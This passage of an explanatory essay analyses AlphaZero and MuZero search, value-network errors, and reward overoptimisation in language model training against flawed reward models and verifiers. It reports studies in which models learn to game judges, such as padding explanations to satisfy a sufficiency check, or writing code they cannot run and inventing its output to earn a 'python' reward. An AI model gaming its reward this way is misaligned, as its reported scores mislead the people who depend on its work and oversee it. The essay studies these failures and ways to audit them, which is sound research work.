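Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same kind of relationship in Connect Four and Pentago, a game about lining up five pieces on a board with rotating quarters. They express it in terms of playing strength $\gamma$, where player $i$ beats player $j$ with probability $\gamma_i/(\gamma_i+\gamma_j)$. Elo is this strength on a logarithmic scale:

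$$\text{Elo} = 400\log_{10}\gamma.$$

If Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of compute $C$, then $\gamma \propto C^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the Elo gain per tenfold increase in compute, divided by 400. In both games $\alpha$ was 0.55, so ten times the compute added 220 Elo points, and an agent with twice its opponent's compute won about 59% of games. Jones's slope in Hex implies an exponent of about 1.25. Neumann and Gros don't know why Hex differs, but suggest that the game or the shape of the networks could be responsible.

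The gains in these studies slow down as training continues. In the measured curves, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies strength by the same factor, so a later round adds less than an earlier one. This differs from the log-odds example, where every round multiplied the odds by the same factor. The slowdown may not be specific to self-play. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted the same straight-line form to systems trained on single-player tasks, with Elo calculated from simulated contests between them.

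### Why the gains level off

The gains must stop at perfect play, where search has nothing left to correct and $g$ falls to zero. Jones's best models levelled off there. In Connect Four, Neumann and Gros saw the trend break only when players came within 10 Elo points of a perfect solver. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that in a game without draws, strength against a fixed opponent could keep rising without bound. That is possible if the opponent always makes some mistake to exploit, but not if the opponent plays perfectly.

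Most runs stop earlier than this. Each of Jones's training runs started near random play, rose steeply and then flattened, often well below perfect play. The steady gains in his results come from switching to larger networks as the compute budget grows. **The scaling laws therefore don't predict that one network will keep improving if we just run more rounds.**

A small network can't learn everything the search finds. Braun trained a network with a thirteenth of the full network's parameters on stored games from the main run. With 100,000 searches per move, it rated 2,873, against 3,251 for the full network with the same amount of search. The small network had trained for 110,000 steps, so too little training is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap.

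Training can also stall while search is still much stronger than the network. Braun's full network was rated 1,658 without search, 2,456 with 100 searches per move and 2,925 with 1,000. Training used between 300 and 600 searches per move, so search was probably adding around 1,000 points. Yet training had plateaued, and Braun expected more of it to add tens of points at most. The program was still about 400 points below the top of the Stockfish scale used to rate it. In terms of the earlier equation, $d$ had grown almost as large as $g$.

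AlphaGo Zero's final network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. The 2,130-point gap shows how much the player relies on search, but more rounds of training might not have raised the network's own rating by that much, because some of what search works out depends on the exact position, and a network of fixed size can't store it all.

So "unbounded" improvement can at most mean that more rounds don't make the player worse, not that strength grows without limit. Even this weaker claim has exceptions. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained AlphaZero-style players on checkers and Oware, a game about capturing seeds. Beyond a certain size, larger networks played worse than smaller ones. Oware players trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so perfect play doesn't explain the decline.

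The largest Oware network first got better at predicting results from early positions, then got worse towards the end of training, even as its predictions for late positions kept improving. In both games pieces leave the board, so many different games reach the same few endings, and these make up an unusually large share of the common training positions. Neumann and Gros suggest that the network fitted these endings at the expense of the openings, where the correct values keep shifting as play improves. Accuracy in the openings matters more, since search can solve most endings without much help from the network. This explanation is incomplete, because removing all the late positions from training didn't fix the problem.

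## Why does search not run away with the errors of the learned value network?

The contrast between games and learned reward models is less clean than it first looks. The rules score finished games exactly, but most positions in a search are unfinished, and there AlphaZero relies on its value network. **The value network is also a learned judge, and the search chooses moves by looking for high ratings from it.**

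A program that picks the move with the highest rating tends to pick moves the network has overrated. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves, all worth exactly 0, and the network's ratings have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The ratings average about 0, but the highest will typically be around +0.2, so a program that plays that move will overestimate the move's value. If the network badly overrates a losing move, the program will probably play it.

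Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) observed this in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. They trained agents with MuZero, then replaced the trained agents' search with a breadth-first search, which tried every action at one depth before going deeper, without using the policy network. One version also replaced MuZero's learned model with the real environment, so the value network was the only learned part the search still used.

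In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, performance collapsed with any amount of breadth-first search. Five steps of search are enough to rate each possible action once, but choosing the highest-rated action worked much worse than following the policy network without search. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the ratings are least accurate for actions the policy rarely takes, and breadth-first search tries every action.

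### What limits the errors within one search

AlphaZero's search judges a move by the average rating of all the positions it visited after that move, not by the highest single rating. Silver and colleagues argue that the network's errors tend to cancel in this average, whereas alpha-beta search, the method Stockfish used, carries the biggest errors up to the top of the tree. If 100 ratings have independent errors of about 0.1 each, their average is off by only about 0.01. But averaging doesn't help when the network overrates every position in a branch for the same reason.

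Averaging can also do harm. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) proves that UCT, the plain search rule from the Hex experiments, can choose worse moves when it searches more, even if its ratings are perfect. The proof applies to artificial games at their harshest setting, where every inferior move from a winning position loses. The search averages good and bad replies until winning and losing moves score about the same.

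For 800 simulations, the proof requires an exploration bonus constant of about 6,200, compared with about 1.4 in the standard formula. But the experiments suggest that the problem also occurs more widely in these games. Chess partly resembles them. In 40–50% of the positions Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move changed which side Stockfish favoured.

The policy network also limits errors, because the search spends few visits on moves with a low prior, where the value network's ratings are worst. Hamrick and colleagues tested this on new mazes in a small version of Ms. Pac-Man. With ordinary MCTS and the real environment, scores began to fall only at 3,125 simulations per move, and they fell much less than with breadth-first search. The penalty for departing from the prior shrinks as visits accumulate, so long searches have less of this protection.

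Near the end of a game, AlphaZero's search can also reach finished positions and use their exact results. None of this fixes an error shared by the value estimates in a branch that is too deep to search to the end.

### A trap that the network overrates

Suppose a player has two moves. The safe move has an average result of +0.1, and the value network rates it correctly. The other move leads into a trap that the value network rates at +0.6, equivalent to winning 80% of games, but players who enter it lose 90%, for an average of −0.8. The refutation is too deep for the search to reach before the player enters the trap, though the opponent usually finds it later. The policy network gives the trap move a probability of 10%.

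Under the PUCT rule with $c_{\text{puct}} = 1$ and 800 simulations, the trap gets 94% of the visits. A single search turns a move that the network rarely chose into its main choice, entirely because of an error.

Training moves follow the visits, so 94% of the games from this position now enter the trap. Most of them end in defeat, and those defeats become training targets for the value network. At a rating of $v = +0.6$, the average value loss over these games is

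$$0.9\,(-1-0.6)^2 + 0.1\,(1-0.6)^2 = 2.32.$$

The loss has its minimum of 0.36 at $v = -0.8$, so training pushes the rating down.

The table shows three rounds of the loop. We assume that each round moves the rating halfway to the true average and that the policy network copies the visit shares exactly. The right half shows the same loop with only the value network frozen.

| Round | Trap's rating, fresh results | Games entering trap | Average result | Trap's rating, frozen network | Games entering trap | Average result |
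|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.60 | 94% | −0.74 | +0.60 | 94% | −0.74 |
| 2 | −0.10 | 16% | −0.05 | +0.60 | 99.7% | −0.80 |
| 3 | −0.45 | 1% | +0.09 | +0.60 | 100% | −0.80 |

When the network is trained on fresh game results, the player gets much worse for one round but has almost completely recovered by the third. Search speeds up the correction because the more the network overrates a position, the more games reach it and the more evidence there is that the rating is too high.

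With the frozen network, the first round is identical, but nothing corrects the error afterwards. The policy network alone would have averaged +0.01 at the start. After three rounds the average result has fallen to −0.80, while the average rating of the chosen move has risen from +0.15 to +0.60. This is reward hacking in a game with exact rules and a self-play opponent. Something similar happens to a language model trained for too long against a fixed reward model.

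**So it isn't the exact rules alone that protect AlphaZero, but the fact that its judge keeps learning from games that the current player has just finished.**

The correction is also incomplete. By the third round, only about one game in a hundred enters the trap, so training gets little new evidence to move the rating from −0.45 to −0.8. This does no harm here because the player already prefers the safe move.

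### An exact result is not an exact evaluation

The rules determine the outcome $z$ of each game exactly, but they don't give the average outcome that $v$ estimates. Averaging 100 games from the trap would still leave a standard error of 0.06.

More games from the same players reduce the sampling error, but they don't measure how better players would do. Suppose neither side can find the refutation, so players who enter the trap really do win 80% of the time. The rating of +0.6 is then correct for current play, even though the position may be lost against perfect play. Training will change the rating only once an opponent or a later search finds the refutation often enough to affect the results.

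Underrated positions are harder to correct than overrated ones. In the reverse case, the network rates a move at −0.8 when it would actually average +0.6. With the same 10% prior, the search gives the move about 2 of its 800 visits. The policy network then learns to give it an even lower probability, and almost no games provide evidence that the rating is wrong. Only the random noise in the priors leads the search to try such moves again.

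The repair also depends on training the value network on results, which expert iteration doesn't require. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* that the value target can be an observed result, the search's own estimate, or a *bootstrapped* target, which combines some observed rewards with an estimate of what comes after them. If the target is the search's own estimate, an error in the value network can feed into the target that is meant to correct it.

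### MuZero: a search without the rules

AlphaZero's search uses exact rules and its training uses exact results, so its success doesn't show whether results alone would be enough. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) partly answers this question with MuZero, which removes the rules from the search but keeps real results in the training.

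MuZero converts the current position into a list of numbers called a hidden state. To look ahead, a *dynamics network* takes the hidden state and a possible move and produces the next hidden state. Another network then predicts a policy and a value from that new state. Training only requires that, over five moves of a real game, the predictions match the visit shares from the searches and the final outcome, so a hidden state doesn't have to represent a legal position, or any position at all.

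The real rules still determine which moves are legal in the current position and who wins the game. Inside the search tree, however, MuZero can consider illegal moves and continue past the end of the game. Even when a line reaches checkmate, the search uses the network's prediction instead of the exact result.

MuZero nonetheless matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it with searches of about 0.1 seconds per move, but in Go it matched a search that used the true rules even at 10 seconds per move. In these games, training on real results was enough to keep a search through learned predictions reliable, even when it ran far longer than the searches used in training.

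Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, examined what such a search contains. They trained small MuZero models on five games, along with a decoder that turns hidden states into pictures of the board or screen. The pictures grew blurrier as the model predicted further ahead. In one search tree for Gomoku, where five stones in a row wins, White completed a row after Black had already won, and the model's value still correctly favoured Black. Across 500 games, the values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game.

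Guei and colleagues also tested whether averaging cancels errors. In 9 × 9 Go, average values over 15 or 30 steps were much more accurate than single values, probably because the model overrated some positions and underrated others. In the video game Pong, averaging made no real difference because the errors tended to be in the same direction. These results support Silver and colleagues' argument for Go, but also show that it depends on the kind of errors a network makes.

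More search improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, where the agent already had the best possible score. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues had found a milder decline across 57 Atari games, where performance levelled off at about 100 simulations and then fell slightly.

One reason may be that the search reaches positions unlike those the model was trained on. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared the model's predictions with the true rewards for every short sequence of actions from many positions. The errors were larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to choose. Models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agent learned later, at least in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, two simple control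 tasks. A search can't reliably find a better policy if the model doesn't predict that the policy is better.

He and colleagues then removed the policy network's guidance by giving every action the same prior. To isolate the model, they also replaced the value network's ratings with random play inside the model. Search without the policy's guidance failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, though it worked to some extent in Cart Pole. With guidance, search improved on the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than a search with the true rules. The policy network in MuZero therefore saves time and also keeps the search near actions that the model was trained on, and new games are needed to widen that range.

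Atari training also differs in its value targets. In board games, MuZero trains on the final outcome. In Atari, it uses bootstrapped targets:

$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{9}u_{t+10} + \gamma^{10}\nu_{t+10}, \qquad \gamma = 0.997.$$

The $u$ terms are the rewards received in the game, and $\nu_{t+10}$ is the search's estimate of the rewards after that. Its weight is $0.997^{10} \approx 0.97$, so if the estimate is too high by 100 points, the target is too high by 97. Real rewards eventually correct such errors, but less directly than a final result does. This indirectness might be one reason search helps less in Atari, but the experiments don't separate its effect from the greater difficulty of modelling a video game.

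### Does AlphaZero optimise winning?

AI researchers disagree about whether AlphaZero optimises winning itself or learned stand-ins for it.

Those who argue that AlphaZero aims at winning point out that, with unlimited simulations, its search would reach the end of every line of play, and the exact results would outweigh any errors in the value network. On this view, the network just stores work that search would otherwise have to repeat. They also note that MCTS programs playing Go often give up territory to make a win safer when ahead and take big risks when behind, which a program maximising territory wouldn't do.

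The opposing case is that training on a reward doesn't make a system pursue that reward. The outcome $z$ changes the network's weights after each game, which strengthens whatever led to good results. That could include a tendency to rate captures highly, because captures and wins often go together. During a game, the search maximises the network's ratings and can't maximise $z$ directly unless it reaches the end of the game.

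The guarantee about unlimited search is real, but it can be useless in practice. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, analysed AlphaZero's search rule on a chain of $D$ decisions. At each step, the player can stop or continue. With 20 steps, stopping immediately pays 0.95, and each delay lowers the payment by 0.05. Only a player who continues all the way to the end gets 1. Every early sign therefore points to stopping. If the policy network gives both choices equal priors, the number of simulations before the search first reaches the best ending is at least

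$$2^{2^{\lfloor D-1-2\log_2(cD)\rfloor}},$$

where $c$ is half of $c_{\text{puct}}$. For $D = 20$ and $c = 2$, this is $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$. (Orseau and Munos print a figure above $10^{200}$ for this case, which doesn't follow from their formula.) Trying every sequence would take only about a million.

This is a worst case, and a policy network that favoured continuing would help greatly. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) notes that such bounds don't explain why tree search works so well in Go with limited simulations. But the bounds do show that a guarantee about infinite search implies very little about 800 simulations. The guarantee is weaker still for MuZero, because its search never uses an exact result, and even unlimited search would only find the best play according to the learned model.

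The examples from Go rule out some stand-ins for winning, such as territory, as the player's goal, but not all of them. The value network's rating is also a stand-in, and a very good one in familiar positions, where a player pursuing a high rating would make the same moves as one pursuing a win. To distinguish the two, we would need positions where the rating differs from the true chance of winning. In the trap example, the first-round player pursues the higher rating and loses, although the training loop then corrects the mistake.

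AlphaZero's training loop keeps adjusting the value network's ratings towards real game results. Once training stops, the network is frozen, so a finished player that repeats the same losing line in every match learns nothing from it. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero got stronger with more thinking time, so its remaining errors can't have been decisive in most positions. But some blind spots in strong Go programs survive even deep search.

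Board games also can't show whether a trained system would pursue the reward signal for its own sake. A player that cared only about the recorded score and a player that cared only about winning would choose the same moves, because the rules provide no way to change the score except by playing.

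## What happens when the same pressure is applied to a flawed judge?

In the trap example, freezing the value network turned a player that corrected itself into one that kept losing while its ratings rose. Language models often train against a reward model that is also frozen.

Measuring the harm requires knowing the true quality of thousands of answers, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded the gold score during the process.

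They did this in two ways. *Best-of-n sampling* draws $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In both cases the true reward rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy's score kept climbing. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, these formulas fit the true reward:

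$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly that gain shrinks. Both depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

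For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so we can work out a whole curve. The table uses $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Answers sampled, $n$ | KL divergence | $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Picking the best of 60,000 answers is then barely better than picking the best of four. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it also predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

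Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Half of any apparent gain is then real, so the true reward still rises. For it to fall, the proxy's error has to be systematic. For example, longer answers might be better within the range the proxy learned from, but the policy might push length far beyond it.

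A penalty on the KL divergence from the original policy didn't help much either. It had the same effect on true reward as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

Replacing the judge looks more promising. If $k$ fresh reward models each cover an equal part of the distance, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra true reward of $\beta d \log k$. At the distance where a single judge's curve peaks, ten judges would give 3.3 times as much true reward. This is a calculation rather than an experimental result, and it assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same for every new judge. It must break down when $k$ is large enough.

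### What more preference data buys

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons made the proxy safer to optimise against, but they didn't find a clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simple model. Each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of the answers is relevant to any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in true quality can't exceed

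$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers and give no information about the rest. The best of $m$ normal draws beats the average by only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$, so the gain grows very slowly with the amount of data. Once $K$ passes the second limit, further optimisation can't raise the ceiling and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

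The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of preference data. With $p = 1$, 600 comparisons support a KL divergence of about 7, and 300,000 comparisons support about 13. Using 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by only 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As $M$ rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak true reward closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. Plain $\log M$ fitted that proxy almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.990, but fitted the larger ones less well. The trend also held when random noise changed a third of the labels, although the fit was looser.

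These tests selected or reweighted existing answers and didn't train a policy. The theory also assumes comparisons chosen in advance, so the limit doesn't apply to a loop that keeps gathering new judgements on its own latest outputs, as AlphaZero does by playing games.

### One exact judge and seven flawed ones

A gold model is still a learned model. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can compute the true score of every answer.

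In this task, a set of rules determines whether to allow or block a request from an AI agent. The decision depends on ten features, such as the user's role, the destination, and whether the message contains personal data. The features have only 124,416 combinations, so a program can check them all and find the smallest sets of features that force each decision. The model is given the request, the rules and the decision, and has to explain the decision in two to four sentences.

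The exact score rewards an explanation for citing the features that matter and leaving out the ones that don't. Suppose exactly three of ten features force a block. An explanation that cites only those three scores 1. One that cites all ten covers everything relevant, but only 30% of what it cites matters, so it scores 0.46.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, for 150 steps against one judge at a time. The exact program scored every explanation throughout, but the researchers used its scores for training only in the exact runs. The final test used 96 requests under rule sets that the model had never trained on. Before this training, the model scored 0.731.

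| Judge | Its fault | How often it ranks the worse explanation higher | Final true score (one per run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Coarse | Can't tell related features apart | 4% | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Stale | Is missing one of the rules | 7% | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model | Uses a language model to decide which features the text cites | 9% | 0.865 |
| Noisy, 5% | Misreads each feature with 5% probability | 8% | 0.821 |
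| Noisy, 15% | Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 19% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noisy, 30% | Misreads each feature with 30% probability | 35% | 0.641 |
| Recall-only | Ignores irrelevant citations | 19% | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | Checks only whether the cited features force the decision | 21% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Outcome-only | Checks only for the right decision word | 45% | 0.714 |

Under the exact judge, the true score rose to a mean of 0.871. Under the sufficiency judge, the first run ended with a reported score of 0.940 and a true score of 0.667, lower than before training. The model had learned to cite nearly every feature, because adding features to a sufficient set can never make it insufficient. The sufficiency judge gave a perfect score to one explanation that cited eight features when only three mattered. That explanation's true score was 0.55. The explanations didn't get longer,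 so a check on length would have missed the problem.

The outcome-only judge failed differently. For each request, the model writes eight explanations, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Almost every explanation contained the right decision word, so all eight usually got full marks and none scored above the average. As a result, the model received no training signal in 137 of the 150 steps.

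By the end of training, the stale judge underrated the explanations by more than 0.3, yet the model did about as well as it did with the exact judge. This is because this kind of training depends on how scores compare within a group. If three answers should score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 but the judge gives them 0.5, 0.35 and 0.2, subtracting the average and dividing by the spread produces the same training signal from both sets of scores.

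When the same amount of misranking reached training, judges that were, on average, too generous did 2.3 times as much damage as judges that were too harsh. A generous judge can reward bad habits that the model can learn, while a harsh judge mostly rejects good examples.

The exact score didn't guarantee success either. In an earlier set-up with larger, unlimited updates and smaller groups, one run against the exact judge collapsed to a true score of about 0.40. Michie's noughts-and-crosses program had a similar problem. Its scores were correct, but its multipliers were too strong.

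### What replicated

Arunkumar and colleagues then rebuilt the training code on different software and hardware and repeated the experiment in eight configurations, using Qwen3-4B and another small model, Phi-3.5-mini. The sufficiency judge overstated the true score every time. In all ten comparisons, the model trained against it had a lower true score than the one trained against the exact judge, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The model also padded its explanations every time. The recall-only judge did more damage than the sufficiency judge, and the stale and coarse judges again did little or none.

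The size of the damage didn't replicate. The sufficiency judge caused a loss of 0.218 points in the original experiment but only 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several possible reasons, including numerical precision and the number of trainable weights, and none accounted for the gap. Noise also did much less harm in the repeat, where misreading 15% of features caused a loss of less than 0.02 points, compared with about 0.2 originally. So we can trust the ranking of the judges more than any number in the table.

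One result suggests that better models may be more vulnerable. Phi-3.5-mini showed almost no damage at first, but after longer initial training had made it better at the task, the sufficiency judge lowered its score by 0.087 points. Arunkumar and colleagues trained no model larger than 4 billion parameters, so it's unclear whether this holds for larger models.

They also trained models on 14 real access policies and found no clear damage from any judge, probably because the untrained model was already good at the task and had little to learn. When the padding model from the first experiment explained decisions under five of these policies, it got the highest average exact score of any model, although the differences were within the margin of error. Padded explanations can score higher even when the score is computed exactly, if the formula doesn't penalise padding enough.

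### Which errors matter?

The results from the stale and coarse judges support a common reply to worries about flawed judges, which is that a judge doesn't have to be perfect. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, make the case for random errors. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short programs, and randomly reversed the test results for all the answers to a problem at once. When they reversed up to 20% of these groups, the final score was within about one percentage point of training with correct results. At 30%, it was about two points lower. (The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20%, the true loss could be nearly three points.)

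The reason is simple. Let $A$ be the correct training signal for a group of answers. Reversing every result turns it into $-A$. If this happens with probability $\varepsilon$, the average signal is

$$(1-\varepsilon)A + \varepsilon(-A) = (1-2\varepsilon)A.$$

At a reversal rate of 20%, the signal still points the right way on average, with 60% of its strength. At 50%, the average signal is zero. Reversing individual answers did more harm than reversing whole groups, and at a rate of 10% it lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864.

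This argument works because the errors change at random each time, so they don't consistently favor any kind of answer. Plesner and colleagues say their controlled tests don't cover persistent blind spots, which real judges tend to have.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested blind spots by training models to add and subtract decimals with a verifier that made the same mistake every time. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a particular format, the models learned to avoid that format and caught up later. Wrongly accepting answers was much worse. Progress stalled when the verifier accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", and performance collapsed when the word was "python".

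Gupta and Joshi's (2026) survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers*, reports that one model reached 85.6% accuracy with correct verification. When the verifier instead favored answers containing "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%, and when it favored "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. Both words are irrelevant to arithmetic, but a model can open with "Certainly!" and then work through the sum as before. To use "python", the models started writing code they couldn't run and made up the output.

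The verifier's error rate at the start of training doesn't predict whether training will collapse or plateau. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse when the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. When it accepted them on both sides, training plateaued instead, even though the verifier made more mistakes.

**A judge's errors do the most harm when they consistently favour worse answers that the policy can learn to produce.** Gupta and Joshi reach a similar conclusion, but they note that random errors can also lower the final result when training time is limited, by up to 30.7 percentage points in one study. They also caution that the pattern may not be general, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used Qwen models.

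### When accepted errors take over

The wrong answers that a flawed verifier accepts don't necessarily become common. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows when they do. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the standard name for training a language model against a verifier. The paper considers a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let $p_G$ be the probability that the policy gives a correct answer and $p_H$ the probability that it gives an accepted wrong answer. The reward is the total, $p = p_G + p_H$, so the training objective doesn't distinguish between the two.

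The simplest case has one prompt and three possible answers, one correct, one wrong but accepted, and one rejected. The log-odds of the accepted error against the correct answer then change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = (1-p)(p_H - p_G).$$

The more often the policy produces an accepted answer, the more often training reinforces it, so whichever accepted answer is already more common increases its lead. If the correct answer is more common at the start, the flawed verifier does no harm here.

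Suppose instead that the policy gives the correct answer 20% of the time, the accepted error 30% of the time and the rejected answer 50% of the time. At first, both accepted answers gain probability from the rejected one, so accuracy improves even as errors make up a growing share of what the verifier accepts. Later, the rejected answer has less probability left to lose. At about 28% correct, 57% accepted errors and 15% rejected, the correct answer starts to lose probability to the error. The reward keeps rising while accuracy falls, as in the curves that Gao and colleagues measured.

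In a neural network, learning about one answer also changes the probabilities of others, which can speed this up or slow it down. Suppose correct answers sound more confident than rejected ones, and accepted errors sound more confident still. Training the policy to sound more confident will then favor the accepted errors most. If those errors sound less confident than the correct answers, the same training will favor the correct answers over them.

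Moya and colleagues saw each of these outcomes in small simulations. When errors made up 10% of the accepted answers at the start, accuracy improved throughout. At 30% it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined from the beginning. Their condition describes the policy at one moment, so we can't use it to predict how a long training run will end.

### Why more rounds can't repair a fixed judge

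Every round of training adds prompts, answers, scores and updates to the record. Moya and colleagues prove that even a careful analysis of this record alone can't guarantee that we'll find the errors the judge accepted.

Suppose the same verifier accepts answers X and Y in two worlds, but only X is correct in the first and only Y in the second. If training starts from the same policy with the same random choices, the first answer is the same in both worlds, so it gets the same score and leads to the same update. This repeats every round, so the two training records are still identical after a million rounds. Any monitor that uses only the record must therefore give the same result in both worlds, and that result will be wrong in one of them.

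The same argument rules out a guaranteed fix. An adjustment that makes Y less likely without making X less likely is what we want in the first world, but in the second it suppresses the correct answer. More rounds against the same judge can't help, because the new scores would be the same in both worlds.

A KL penalty doesn't solve this problem. It keeps the policy close to a reference policy, which limits how much the probability of accepted errors can change. With a KL divergence of 0.02, for example, the change is at most 10 percentage points. But the penalty doesn't determine the direction of the change, and if the reference makes more errors than the current policy, pulling the policy back towards it increases errors.

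This is a worst-case result. In practice, people usually know something about what a correct answer looks like. In the exact-judge experiment, for example, anyone who knew that a good explanation should be selective could have caught the padding by counting the cited features. This doesn't contradict the proof, because that knowledge about correctness comes from outside the record.

### What audits add

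An *audit* shows whether an accepted answer is correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to adjust each training update. They first find the change to the network that would make the audited errors less likely, then remove any part of it that would slow the growth in total acceptance. Since every accepted answer is either correct or an error, the adjustment must increase correct answers by as much as it reduces errors.

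One experiment tested this on a small language model that had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was enough to pass. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When audits covered every accepted answer, 97.2% were correct. When they covered a random quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% were correct.

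This was an easy case for audits because it had one obvious shortcut and perfectly accurate labels. The theoretical guarantee requires the correction to be strong enough throughout training and the audits to cover every kind of error the policy makes, since an unaudited error can keep growing.

Auditing may also have to be frequent. Gupta and Joshi report that in the arithmetic experiments, using a trusted verifier on every tenth step was enough to turn a plateau into a delay. Preventing a collapse required using one on every second step, and even then the model kept using the magic word.

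AlphaZero's finished games serve as audits of its value network, and search concentrates them on the positions that the network rates highly.

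## What makes the result of a game a score that can be trusted?

Finished games can correct AlphaZero's value network only if their results are right. People call these results exact, but the word covers three separate properties:

1. *Definition.* The rules say what winning is, so there is no further aim for the score to miss.
2. *Calculation.* The computer works out the result without error.
3. *Confinement.* The player can affect the result only by making legal moves.

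A score can have some of these properties and lack others. A computer can count a helpdesk's closed tickets perfectly, but the count isn't what the company wants. When the careless scorekeeper gave Nought a win for holding the bottom right corner, the recorded result was wrong even though the rules defined winning correctly.

### Winning by half a point

Go is a good test of the definition because every game played to the end has a margin in points, which the outcome $z$ ignores. AlphaGo and its descendants often give points away once they are winning. The professional player Michael Redmond, who reviewed games that AlphaGo played against itself, often saw a lead of 1.5 or 2.5 points shrink to half a point over the last 20 moves or so, but never turn into a loss. These moves didn't always make the win safer. When every sensible move wins, they all have a value of +1, so training doesn't favour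 the ones that keep the points.

This does no harm in a tournament. But someone who wants to learn the best endgame move gets poor advice, because for that user winning is only a proxy for good play.

Training on the margin of victory seems a natural remedy. Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Leela Zero Score*, using Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero. They trained the program on a 9 × 9 board to predict and maximise the final point difference instead of the chance of winning. They stopped after 1.4 million self-play games, when the last 80,000 had produced no better network.

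The resulting player was coherent but weak. It won 48% of its games against a win-trained network rated about 3,000 and 15.5% against one rated about 3,500. It also lost 14 of 15 games to Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, despite having a clear advantage in several. In balanced positions it repeatedly pressed for a larger margin instead of settling for a narrow win, and lost as a result.

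A simple example shows why a score-trained player might do this. Suppose one move wins by 1 point for certain, and another wins by 20 points 60% of the time and loses by 10 points otherwise. The second move has an average margin of

$$0.6 \times 20 - 0.4 \times 10 = 8 \text{ points},$$

so a player that maximises the margin takes the gamble and loses 40% of these games.

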